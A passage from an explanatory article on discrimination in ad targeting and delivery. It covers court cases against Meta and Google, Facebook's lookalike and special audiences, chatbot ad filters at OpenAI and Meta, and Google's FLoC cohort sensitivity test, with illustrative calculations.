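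Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, proposes another route in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020). Wachter uses "affinity profiling" to mean grouping people by their assumed interests rather than by traits they are known to have. A platform can say that it targets people interested in disability services, not disabled people. Wachter responds with cases in which the EU Court of Justice protected people who did not have the trait. In *Coleman* (2008), the court held that an employer may not treat a worker badly because her child is disabled. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't easily read them. The court let a non-Roma shopkeeper rely on the law against ethnic discrimination.

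If courts extended this to ads, the 95 non-disabled users could complain along with the 135 disabled ones, and nobody would have to reveal a disability to sue. They would still have to connect the treatment to the trait. Coleman's employer knew about her child, and everyone in the Bulgarian town knew which district was Roma, but with an unnamed cluster, someone would first have to show that the group is linked to disability.

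European equality bodies have found unlawful discrimination in ad delivery, though so far only on the basis of sex. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. France's Défenseur des droits, a public rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and classed the practice as indirect discrimination. Both cases relied on test ads that the campaign group Global Witness had not targeted by sex, and both bodies held Meta responsible for the skewed delivery. Neither ruling binds Meta as a court judgment would.

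The US government, by contrast, has moved away from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The EEOC, which had received the truck drivers' charge against Meta, told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

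An executive order can't repeal a statute, though, and private lawsuits continue. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused in July to let an applicant-screening company appeal early against an age claim based on disparate impact. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about applicant-screening software, a judge allowed one applicant's disability claim to proceed in June after she added allegations of proxy discrimination, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026).

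Job ads may be harder to challenge than screening software. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law's disparate-impact provision doesn't protect outside applicants, and someone who never saw the ad has even less connection to the employer than an applicant does.

### California: Liapes and Haynie

California's Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination, so a plaintiff can't win just by showing that a neutral practice affects one group more. Claims under the Act are therefore a good test of whether a court will treat automated sorting as intentional.

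Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user without life insurance, sued over ads that she said Facebook had kept from her because of her age and sex. A trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that Facebook's tools were neutral, but the California Court of Appeal reversed in September 2023. The appeals court had to assume that her allegations were true, and she had alleged that all three tools at issue used age and gender directly: the menu on which advertisers set an age range, the Lookalike Audiences tool, and the delivery algorithm. The court reasoned that a tool that expressly relies on age is not neutral, so her claim was about intentional discrimination. Evidence of a skewed audience could help prove intent but wouldn't be enough alone.

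The judges also held that a commercial motive does not excuse the practice. A business may reward customers for meeting a condition that anyone could meet, such as presenting a coupon or wearing a shirt of a certain colour, but it may not sort them by sex to increase its profits. This distinction would make it harder for a plaintiff to challenge sorting by behaviour. Watching videos with captions, for example, is on its face a condition that anyone could meet.

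Facebook also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content others provide. The court held that the protection didn't apply because Facebook had required users to give their age, required advertisers to choose an age range, and allegedly used age in delivery. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

Goldman (2023), in *Does California’s Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, faults the court for finding that Facebook could have aided advertisers' discrimination without discussing a recent US Supreme Court decision on what counts as aiding and abetting. The ACLU, in *California’s Court of Appeals Rules that Meta Can't Evade Liability*, welcomes the ruling as a way of holding platforms to the rules that already apply to physical businesses. The appeal decided only that the case could go ahead, not whether Facebook had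 discriminated.

*Haynie v. Google* tests how far *Liapes* extends. The plaintiffs, Richard Haynie and Constance Adler Galloway, are both over 60. When the case was new, Daily Journal's *Most people want to see fewer ads online* (2024) reported their claim that Google takes birth dates from services such as Gmail and helps insurers and financial companies use them to target ads. The plaintiffs allege that advertisers used these tools to direct certain insurance and banking ads to younger people.

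On 11 June 2026, Judge Beth McGowen of the Santa Clara County Superior Court let the case proceed. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise group that supports Google, quotes parts of her order in a letter to the appeal court (2026). McGowen accepted that businesses may sometimes charge age groups different prices but held that showing them different ads was a separate matter. She also found that Google had not shown that the alleged discrimination was neither arbitrary nor invidious. On Section 230, she counted it against Google that it knew advertisers could misuse its tools and had restricted those tools for housing, jobs and certain financial products, but not for the ads in this case.

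Google asked the California Court of Appeal's Sixth District to intervene before trial, and several business groups wrote in support. Their main argument is that the Unruh Act forbids only arbitrary, invidious or unreasonable distinctions, and that matching ads to age is none of these. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) gives the examples of a broker who sells insurance that supplements Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and a pharmacy that promotes shingles vaccines to people over 50. The Act sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation, so a class of 1,000 people could claim at least $4 million.

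The Medicare and vaccine examples are good ones, but they are the easiest cases for Google because age determines who can use the Medicare product and who needs the vaccine. Age doesn't determine who can open an ordinary bank account, and Liapes said she would have qualified for the life insurance she missed. The business groups' reading could protect the vaccine ad without protecting every ad that sells better to young people.

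The Chamber also warns that businesses would respond by advertising less. It cites a study in which display ads became 65% less effective at changing people's stated intention to buy after European privacy rules limited the data available to advertisers. Those rules restricted much more than age, so the figure doesn't measure how removing age alone would affect ads.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that plaintiffs must show arbitrariness from the start, and that McGowen wrongly put the burden on Google. It adds that *Liapes* never decided whether age-based advertising was arbitrary, because Facebook had not argued that public policy justified it. Google does make that argument, and the distinction is fair, since *Liapes* accepts in a footnote that a strong public policy can make different treatment lawful and notes that Facebook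 had not claimed one. But *Liapes* also rejects profit as an excuse, so Google would need a justification other than higher sales from targeted ads.

Other supporters want the case dismissed regardless of what the Unruh Act means. CCIA's *Application for Permission to File Amicus Curiae Letter and Amicus Curiae Letter* (2026), from a technology trade association, argues that Section 230 protects a company that offers the same neutral tools to every advertiser. The Copia Institute, a think tank, argues that ads are expression and that advertisers have a constitutional right to choose their audience, according to Techdirt's *Another California Court Has Now Broken Media Advertising* (2026). The article adds that California contradicts itself by also passing laws that require platforms to withhold some content from people because of their age.

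In late August 2026, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Google LLC v. Superior Court of California* (2026) still listed the petition as pending.

### An age selector and sorting that no one chose

When an advertiser uses an age selector to limit an ad to people aged 25–45, the ad's settings record that decision. The platform offers the selector and applies the chosen range. That range excludes every 61-year-old, however likely they are to buy. A plaintiff can use the settings to prove both the use of age and the exclusion.

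Ad delivery leaves no such record. The claim about the delivery algorithm in *Liapes* survived because Liapes alleged that the algorithm gives heavy weight to age and gender. If Facebook showed at trial that its relevance model received neither, she would have to rely on the skewed audience and the argument about proxies. Her case would then look much more like a disparate-impact claim, which the Unruh Act doesn't allow. A company can therefore improve its legal position by removing age from the inputs, even if the audience barely changes.

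Suing the advertiser instead may not work either. Shah, a 37-year-old man, sued Woodbury University but not Facebook, complaining that the university's Facebook ads went only to women aged 18 to 24. A California appeal court rejected the claim in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn’t Get Wanted (?) Ads*). By Shah's account, Facebook's algorithm would have narrowed the audience whatever the university selected, so the university had not substantially helped Facebook to discriminate. The Interactive Advertising Bureau and Network Advertising Initiative want plaintiffs suing Google to have to show that a particular advertiser used the tools in an arbitrary or invidious way. Applied to ad delivery, that standard would rule out most claims, because no advertiser chose who saw the ad.

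In a Washington, D.C. lawsuit, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users, the pattern that Imana and colleagues measured in 2024. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes it as one of the few lawsuits to focus only on ad delivery. On 24 July 2025, a judge refused to dismiss any part of the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*.

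The District's Human Rights Act, unlike the Unruh Act, expressly covers practices with a discriminatory effect. The plaintiffs also have evidence that Meta knew of the problem. The complaint, as quoted in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *New Lawsuit Challenges Big Tech Firm Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, refers to a January 2023 report in which Meta acknowledged researchers' concerns that its system might favour certain groups even when advertisers choose very broad audiences.

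In California, older people must prove intent to win an Unruh Act claim, but disabled people need not if their claim rests on a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). A disabled user who missed an ad on Facebook would have difficulty using this exception, because *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022), which the *Liapes* court cites for the exception, also held that a retail website with no physical shop is not a "place of public accommodation" under the ADA.

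## Removing labels, targeting options and topics

The simplest way to keep a trait out of advertising is to list what the system may not use. A company can apply this list to its model's input data, to the audience options it offers advertisers, or to the pages and conversations that ads may appear beside.

### Removing fields from the model's inputs

Researchers use "unawareness" to mean leaving a trait out of a model's inputs in the hope that the output won't depend on it. Doing this usually has some effect, but often a small one, because training makes the model rely more on the remaining proxies for the trait.

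Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for the insurance ad and half of them are over 55. Older users click on it 1% of the time and younger users 3% of the time, regardless of their other habits. Of the older users, 80% use large text on their phones, compared with 10% of the younger users. A model that receives age learns the two click rates, so text size doesn't improve its predictions. If age is removed, text size becomes its best predictor.

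| Text size | Older users | Younger users | Average click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 | 50 | 1.2% |
| Normal | 100 | 450 | 2.6% |

At a bid of $2, the ad in the earlier auction needed an estimated click rate above 2%, so it now goes to everyone with normal text, which includes 90% of the younger users and 20% of the older ones. With age in the model, it would have reached all of the younger users and none of the older ones. Removing age from the model has narrowed the gap from 100 percentage points to 70, and the model now depends on text size, which it did not use before. If engineers remove text size too, training will shift the weight to the next best signal, perhaps how long someone has had an account. Each deletion can also remove information about people's interests that is unrelated to age.

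Facebook tried unawareness on a large scale with its lookalike audiences. To build one, an advertiser uploads names, email addresses or phone numbers of people it already knows, such as its customers. Facebook matches them to accounts to form a source audience, then builds a larger audience of other users who share "common qualities" with it. The advertiser chooses a country and the share of its population to include, from 1% to 10%.

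A simple way to do this would be to average the embeddings of the source audience and take the users closest to the average. If the average were (0.8, 0.3), Dana, at (0.9, 0.2), would be 0.14 away and Walter, at (0.3, 0.8), would be 0.71 away, so Dana would get into the audience long before Walter. If Walter's embedding came from his behaviour, deleting his birth date from his profile wouldn't move him any closer.

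In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others and agreed to change the tool for housing, credit and job ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code and "interested in" profile field. It could still use their country, region, profession, field of study and online activity.

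Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They uploaded lists of 10,000 voters whose age and gender were on public record, built both types of audience from each list, and showed both the same plain ad for Google Search. When the list contained only women, the people who saw the ad were 96.1% female with the lookalike tool and 91.2% female with the special one. When it contained only men, they were over 99% and over 95% male. The results for age were similar. Lists of 18- to 24-year-olds led to an average age of about 22, and lists of people 65 and over led to averages between 57 and 63.

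Facebook's delivery system probably added a skew of its own, since a half-male list produced a lookalike audience in which about 70% of those who saw the ad were men. But a skew towards men can't explain why the list of women led to an audience that was 91% female. The ad stayed the same, so the difference between the lists must have carried over into the audiences that Facebook built from them.

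For race, the auditors built audiences from 10,000 Black and 10,000 white voters in North Carolina. They then used Facebook's audience size estimates to work out how many people in each audience were on much larger lists of Black and white voters.

| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
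| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test the special tool was no better than the lookalike tool. Given a list of Black voters, it was five times as likely to include a Black voter as a white one, compared with about four times for the lookalike tool. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 separate samples of each group, the special tool was slightly less skewed. Both results cover only the voters whose race was on record, who were a minority of each audience. A similar test with registered Democrats and Republicans found a smaller skew, which also remained after the political views field was removed.

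The auditors also simulated an employer looking for people like its current staff, using Facebook's employees as the source. The special tool's audience for a job ad was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, and thought the tool probably worked as agreed. That is a problem for any rule that judges a model by its inputs. In August 2019, HUD proposed letting companies defend themselves against disparate-impact claims by showing that their model's inputs were not close proxies for a protected trait. A model could pass this test on every field and still recover the trait from a combination of fields. In a June 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences and to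 work on ad delivery.

### Removing options from the advertiser's menu

In November 2021, Meta announced that it would remove targeting options that referred to health, race or ethnicity, religion, political affiliation or sexual orientation. Its examples included "Chemotherapy", "World Diabetes Day", "Jewish holidays" and "same-sex marriage". The change took effect on 19 January 2022, with a grace period for campaigns already running. As of 2025, Meta had not restored the options. Meta stressed that the options reflected what people had interacted with, not who they were, but it removed them because of concerns that advertisers could use them to harm people in underrepresented groups.

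The removal makes some abuses harder. An advertiser can no longer tick a box to send gay users a hostile message, or assume that whoever clicks on an ad aimed at "Chemotherapy" is probably ill. But advertisers kept their customer lists, and outside housing, credit and jobs they also kept lookalike audiences. A shop that sells wigs to cancer patients can upload its past customers and ask for similar people. It can also run the ad without targeting and ask Facebook to find buyers. The relevance model then learns from the first sales what buyers have in common, and many of the people it picks during delivery will be cancer patients, although the shop made no sensitive targeting choice.

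Google's restrictions depend on what an advertiser sells as well as which audience it chooses. As of 2025, its policy on personalised ads listed sensitive interest categories under headings such as personal hardship, identity and belief, and sexual interests. An advertiser whose product falls into a sensitive category can't target ads using its own list of customers or website visitors. The health category covers disabilities, even when an ad addresses a carer. For housing, jobs and consumer finance in the US and Canada, Google also bars targeting by age, gender, parental status, marital status or zip code. Age is otherwise an ordinary targeting option.

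Google's rule on health would forbid the wheelchair remarketing that Datta and colleagues suspected in 2014, but Google also has to enforce it. In January of that year, Canada's privacy commissioner found that a man who had searched for a sleep apnoea device was then shown ads for such devices on unrelated websites. Google's policy already prohibited this kind of targeting, and Google acknowledged that some advertisers had not complied.

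A menu of targeting options is at least easy to inspect, because an auditor can read it without knowing any user's traits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, reports that YouTube's auditors handled the ban on ads based on sensitive profiling with an "allow list" approach, which relies on advertisers having no option to select sensitive data. This approach provides good evidence about targeting, but it doesn't show whether the delivery system combines ordinary data into a stand-in for health, which the Act may also forbid.

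### Keeping ads away from sensitive conversations

Context filters use what surrounds the ad rather than the user's profile. ChatGPT's filters are the main current example for chatbots. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for US adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were available in over 40 countries by the end of August and were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google also shows ads around the AI-written summaries in its search results, while Anthropic says it will keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads.

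OpenAI's launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The company narrowed this rule in April, when it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). The version of 20 November bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and from those involving serious mental distress, grief, loneliness or financial hardship. It also bars them beside political advocacy. A passing mention of these subjects does not necessarily block an ad. An ad can therefore appear with a general question about how vaccines work, but should not appear with a question about the user's own chemotherapy.

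This rule governs where an ad appears, while a separate personalisation setting governs what data the system may use to choose it. The system uses the current conversation even when personalisation is off. When it is on, OpenAI may also use past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads. OpenAI said in October that personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, but its EU privacy policy provides for them. According to KIberblick's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), the policy allows personalised ads to use earlier chats if the user consents, while generic ads can use the current chat, location, time of day and device type without consent.

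Priya, a hypothetical user with personalisation switched on, asks ChatGPT on Monday how to cope with fatigue from multiple sclerosis, and no ad appears. On Thursday she asks what to pack for a weekend in Lisbon. This is an ordinary topic, so two advertisers compete for the ad space. In a simplified auction, a travel insurer bids $4 a click and a luggage brand's ad is worth six cents per impression.

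| What the model uses on Thursday | Estimated click rate for insurance | Value of the insurance ad | Ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's chat only | 2% | 8 cents | insurance |
| Thursday's chat and Monday's | 1% | 4 cents | luggage |

In the second row, the model has learned that people who discuss long-term illness rarely click on this insurer's ads. Because of Monday's conversation, Priya does not see the insurance ad, even though on both days OpenAI followed its rule against placing ads beside health conversations. To prevent this, OpenAI would also have to keep health-related signals in one conversation from affecting the ads in another.

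OpenAI has made that promise for some data but not clearly for a conversation like Priya's. Some US users can connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, says the company does not target ads using data synced from these accounts. The notice also says that conversations using the data can create memories, which OpenAI may use to personalise ads. The help page *Health in ChatGPT* extends the promise to conversations that use the connected data. But the two documents conflict on whether OpenAI may train models on those conversations, so it isn't clear that the help page's wider promise about ads still holds.

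Priya has connected no medical records, so neither promise covers her. The help page on ads says that they won't appear near health conversations and that advertisers never receive users' health information, but it doesn't exclude past health chats from personalisation. The 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the company doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". That wording may not cover her either, because she named her illness herself, so nobody had to infer it, and a model that only predicts clicks may never label her as ill.

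OpenAI has made no clear public commitment to filter out such signals, though it may well do so internally. Users can turn off the use of past chats and memory for ads, or ask health questions in a Temporary Chat, which neither uses nor updates memory.

Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose ads on its social platforms, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Meta says it won't use conversations about subjects such as health, political views and sexual orientation for this purpose, but that it is unclear how Meta will moderate these topics. If the filter works, Monday's conversation can't affect Thursday's ad. In principle, this protects Priya better than OpenAI's placement rule does, but it needs software that recognises that Monday's conversation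 is about health.

Neither company's rule covers information that reaches the ad system from outside the chat. OpenAI now lets advertisers use custom audiences, and its May privacy policy says it may receive data from advertisers about users' purchases to measure and improve its ads. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or bid for results such as sales. A system trained on those outcomes can learn the same correlations as Facebook's, whatever the conversation is about.

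OpenAI avoids part of the discrimination problem by refusing ads for individual jobs and homes. But it accepts ads for insurance, mortgages, credit cards and personal loans from approved advertisers in the US. Topic filters also don't affect which users see any ads at all. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that a study published in August found lower-income users were more likely to see ads. Some difference is to be expected, since the more expensive plans have no ads.

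### Filters that block too little or too much

A filter that looks for illness will probably let through a request for a hotel in Lisbon with step-free access, because the request doesn't mention a health condition, even though it is a fairly strong sign of disability. Chatbot conversations are full of such details. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* argues that it is harder to advertise safely beside these conversations than beside searches because the conversations are often personal and subjective.

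Advertisers can also use these details. OpenAI lets them supply "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which their product may be relevant, so a travel company could write "step-free hotels". The hints don't guarantee placement, and advertisers get only aggregate reports, but they can add a tracking code to the link behind an ad. If the company uses a separate code for ads with that hint, a visitor who arrives with the code probably came from a conversation about accessible travel. If the visitor then books a room, the company can connect that information to a name.

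A broader filter would catch the hotel question, along with many others. The narrow filter blocks ads only when people discuss their own disability, while the broad one blocks ads in any conversation connected with access or impairment. In this example with invented numbers, both filters work perfectly, and 100,000 users, 6,000 of them disabled, each have one conversation.

| Subject of the conversation | Disabled users | Other users | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
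|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own disability | 1,000 | 0 | no ads | no ads |
| Step-free hotels and routes | 1,200 | 800 | ads | no ads |
| Buying a stairlift or hearing aid | 600 | 900 | ads | no ads |
| Anything else | 3,200 | 92,300 | ads | ads |

The narrow filter leaves ads on 3,500 conversations about access or equipment, and just over half of the people in those conversations are disabled, compared with 6% of all users. The broad filter stops that signal from affecting which ads appear beside those conversations. But it also hides stairlift ads from 1,500 people who are trying to buy a stairlift or a hearing aid, most of whom are shopping for someone else or for a need they don't regard as a disability.

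Apple's App Store has no such filter. In tests for *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026), searches on subjects related to health, sexuality and religion returned an ad matched to the subject as the first result, even with personalised ads turned off. The paper objects that Apple never asked for consent to use these searches for advertising. But some people who search for a hearing app will be glad to see one advertised, and a ban on matching ads to such searches would remove those ads too.

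Charities face similar trade-offs. When Meta announced in 2021 that it would remove targeting options, it acknowledged that some advertisers valued them for promoting social causes. A diabetes charity lost an easy way to reach people interested in World Diabetes Day, while a company with a long customer list could still build a lookalike audience. On ChatGPT, approved US advertisers may run disease-awareness campaigns that don't advocate policies, but OpenAI won't place the ads in a conversation with someone who has just described having the disease. Outside the US, OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare ads. It doesn't accept public service announcements from governments in any country.

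*Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four people considered a hypothetical chatbot that chooses ads using intimate disclosures. They worried that it would show casino promotions to people who had admitted a gambling problem, and that queer users would see hostile communities while supportive ones became harder to find. OpenAI bans gambling ads and doesn't place ads in conversations focused on contentious identity issues. These rules address the first worry but could make it harder for a support group to reach people through advertising.

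A broad filter can also create a new disparity. In the example, it removes ads from 47% of disabled users' conversations and 2% of everyone else's. This matters little for luggage ads, but the filter would also remove ads for insurance and bank accounts. Disabled users would be about 26 times as likely as others to have a conversation where those ads could not appear.

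## Testing clusters whose meaning nobody knows

A company can write a filter for stairlifts or hearing aids because it knows which subject to block. It can't do that for a cluster known only by a number, but it can measure how much the cluster differs from the rest of the population and block it if the difference is too large. Google tried this in 2021 with Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which it dropped in January 2022. Outsiders can examine FLoC in unusual detail because Google published the clustering method, the test and the number of clusters that failed.

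Google designed FLoC to replace third-party cookies, which let an advertising company recognise the same browser across websites. Chrome would use a person's browsing history to put them in a group of thousands, called a cohort, and would give websites only the cohort's number. A trial began on 30 March 2021 in ten countries, including the US, India and Brazil. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, reported that Google enrolled users without notifying them (EFF, 2021).

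### From a week of browsing to a cohort number

The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering* is Google's technical account of the trial. Chrome based a user's cohort on the domains they had visited in the past seven days, ignoring which pages they had read. It counted a domain only if one of its pages loaded ads or requested a cohort number, and it gave no cohort to anyone with fewer than seven domains.

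Chrome then used a method called SimHash to turn the domains into a fingerprint. It converted each domain name into a fixed list of 50 random-looking numbers, added the lists together position by position, and kept only the sign of each total. This shortened example has three sites and three positions, with 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one.

| Site | First position | Second position | Third position |
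|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| Recipes | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bus times | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Total | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fingerprint | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the user also visits a gardening site with the numbers −0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the totals become 0.2, −0.4 and 0.9, and the fingerprint stays the same. People who visit mostly the same sites therefore tend to get similar fingerprints. But the numbers depend only on the domain name, so the method treats two hearing-aid shops as no more alike than a hearing-aid shop and a football club.

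To form the cohorts, Google's servers counted the fingerprints of users who synced their browsing history with Google and had left certain ad settings on. The servers separated fingerprints starting with 0 from those starting with 1, then kept dividing each group by the next digit as long as both parts would have at least 2,000 of these users. A group of 3,900 could not be split, because at least one part would have fallen below 2,000.

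This produced 33,872 cohorts, each defined by the first 13 to 20 digits of a fingerprint. Nobody chose what any cohort would represent. Despite FLoC's name, the trial didn't use federated learning, a way of training a model across many devices.

### The sensitivity test

Google then checked whether each cohort visited sensitive websites unusually often, using the sensitive categories in its existing ad policy. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, give the rule, which blocks a cohort if, for any category:

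Cohort's rate of visits − population's rate of visits > t

Google set t at 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the rate for medical sites was 6% in the population and 17% in a cohort, the 11-point difference would block the cohort. Chrome would then withhold the cohort's number from websites. In the trial, 792 cohorts failed, about 2.3% of the total.

Software can apply this rule without anyone interpreting the cohort. In *Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC)*, WICG's public explainer for the proposal, Google promised to evaluate only whether a cohort might be sensitive, "without learning why". This helps protect privacy because Google doesn't have to record that cohort 17,000 consists of people with a particular illness.

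A lower t gives more protection but blocks more cohorts, making the system less useful to advertisers. Google used synced browsing histories to estimate how many cohorts different thresholds would block before choosing 0.1. A very low threshold would also block some cohorts by chance. If 30% of the population visits political sites, the share in a random group of 2,000 people will typically be about one point higher or lower. At t = 0.01, about one random group in six would fail on that category alone, while at t = 0.1 almost none would.

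The rule is based on t-closeness, which *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) proposed for publishing tables of personal records. Suppose a hospital publishes its records without names but with each patient's age range and part of their postcode. If 40% of the patients who share an age range and partial postcode have heart disease, compared with 5% of all patients, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in that group learns that the neighbour is more likely than the average patient to have heart disease. To limit this, t-closeness requires the distribution of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. That distance counts shortfalls as well as excesses, whereas Google's rule counts only excesses.

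### What the rule lets through

These invented cases show what would have happened at t = 0.1 if Google had known its users' traits and applied the rule to them directly.

| Group | Share of all users | Share of the cohort | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a rare illness | 1% | 10% | +9 points | passes |
| Disabled people | 6% | 0% | −6 points | passes |
| People aged 55 or over | 28% | 11% | −17 points | passes |
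| People aged 55 or over | 28% | 39% | +11 points | blocked |

The cohort in the first row passes even though the illness is ten times as common there as in the population. Li and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their original paper. Their measure gives the same distance for a rise from 1% to 11% as for a rise from 40% to 50%, although the first multiplies the rate by 11 and the second by only 1.25.

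The problem gets worse when an advertiser combines cohorts. If the cohorts are the same size and the illness affects 10% of the members in one of every 20, those higher-rate cohorts contain half of everyone who has it. An employer that avoided them would exclude half of the people with the illness and fewer than 5% of everyone else, even though each cohort would have passed the test.

*Publishing Microdata with a Robust Privacy Guarantee* (Cao and Karras, 2012) proposes limiting the relative increase instead. Under one version of the rule, no trait could be more than twice as common in a cohort as in the population, so an illness with a prevalence of 1% could affect at most 2% of a cohort. This would block the first cohort in the table, but it is hard to apply to very rare traits. If one person in 2,000 has a condition, a random cohort of 2,000 has about an 8% chance of containing three or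 more people with it, which would be enough to fail. A company testing for dozens of rare conditions would block a large share of its cohorts by chance.

The second and third rows matter more for job ads, where the harm is exclusion. An employer that bids only on those two cohorts will reach no disabled people in one and few older people in the other. Google built its rule to stop a cohort's number from revealing that someone probably had a trait, so the rule did not count shortfalls. Cao and Karras also leave them out of their basic rule, because a lower probability of having a sensitive trait usually protects a person's privacy.

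Counting shortfalls at the same threshold would catch the missing older people but not the missing disabled people. A group that makes up 6% of users can never fall more than 6 points short, so a cohort could exclude it completely and still pass. Adding "not disabled" as a category wouldn't help, since its share would rise only from 94% to 100%. A test for exclusion would have to compare shares in relative terms, for example by failing any cohort where a group's share is less than half its share of the population.

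For age, the result also depends on which brackets the test uses. A cohort's share of people could be 9 points above the population's in each of the brackets 55–64, 65–74 and 75 and over. Its share of people aged 55 and over would then be 27 points higher than the population's, but no single bracket would exceed the limit. Li and colleagues' measure handles this better because it accounts for how far apart the values are. With seven equally spaced brackets, moving those 27 points from the three youngest brackets to the three oldest gives a distance of 0.18, well above 0.1.

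### Testing websites instead of people

Google had no data on its users' traits, so it tested cohorts by the websites their members visited. EFF objected that this only checked whether advertisers could target visitors to particular sites, an easier question than whether they could target vulnerable people. People with depression, for example, may have similar browsing habits without ever visiting a site about depression. The test might also wrongly fail a cohort of nurses because they often visit medical sites.

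Age is the clearest example of the gap. Digiday's *‘We can’t un-FLoC ourselves’*, which reported on Google's method during the trial, lists categories such as race, religion, political affiliation and health, but not age. A cohort made up entirely of people over 65 could pass if its members didn't visit too many medical sites or other sites on Google's list.

*Privacy analysis of FLoC*, from Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, raises another problem: a cohort can pass as a whole even though a subgroup within it would fail. Suppose 5% of the population visits a certain kind of sensitive site. A cohort of 2,000 people has 1,800 English speakers, 4% of whom visit such sites, and 200 French speakers, 50% of whom do. The cohort's overall rate is 8.6%, so it passes easily. But a website can usually detect a browser's language, so it can combine that with the cohort number to infer that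 a French speaker in this cohort has a 50% chance of being interested in the sensitive subject.

Blocking a cohort could also reveal something about its members. EFF argued that trackers would see that these users had no cohort and conclude that Google had classed them as sensitive. But Chrome also withheld the cohort number from people who had recently cleared their history, were browsing in private mode or had visited too few sites, and it didn't tell websites the reason. A missing number was therefore only weak evidence that a user's cohort had been blocked, though a tracker that could rule out the other reasons would learn more from it.

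Google's promise not to learn what a cohort meant didn't bind anyone else, so outsiders could come to know more about a cohort than Google, which had approved it. In another post that month, EFF (2021) pointed out that companies with other information about their users could work out what kinds of people a cohort contained. A pharmacy whose customers log in, for example, could record their cohort numbers and count which ones often buy diabetes supplies. CafeMedia, which sells ads for many websites, reported starting this kind of analysis in *Early Status of the FLoC Origin Trials*. It grouped cohorts with consecutive numbers, because their members had similar fingerprints and therefore similar browsing histories.

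Google recognised that testing who was in each cohort would be better in principle. According to WICG, evaluating cohorts for fairness would require data on how many members of each were in the sensitive categories, which "could be difficult or intrusive to obtain".

### Applying the test to race and income

Berke and Calacci, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, had the kind of data Google lacked. The market research company comScore had paid or otherwise rewarded people to install software that recorded which websites they visited, and had asked them about their household's race and income. The researchers had a year of this data from 2017, covering 93,808 machines before they filtered out weeks with too little browsing.

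The researchers first checked whether browsing differed by race and income in ways a clustering algorithm could pick up. They compared each racial and income group's visits to the 10 most popular sites with those of everyone in the data, then did the same for the top 20, and so on up to the top 100. Every group differed significantly, while a randomly chosen group did not.

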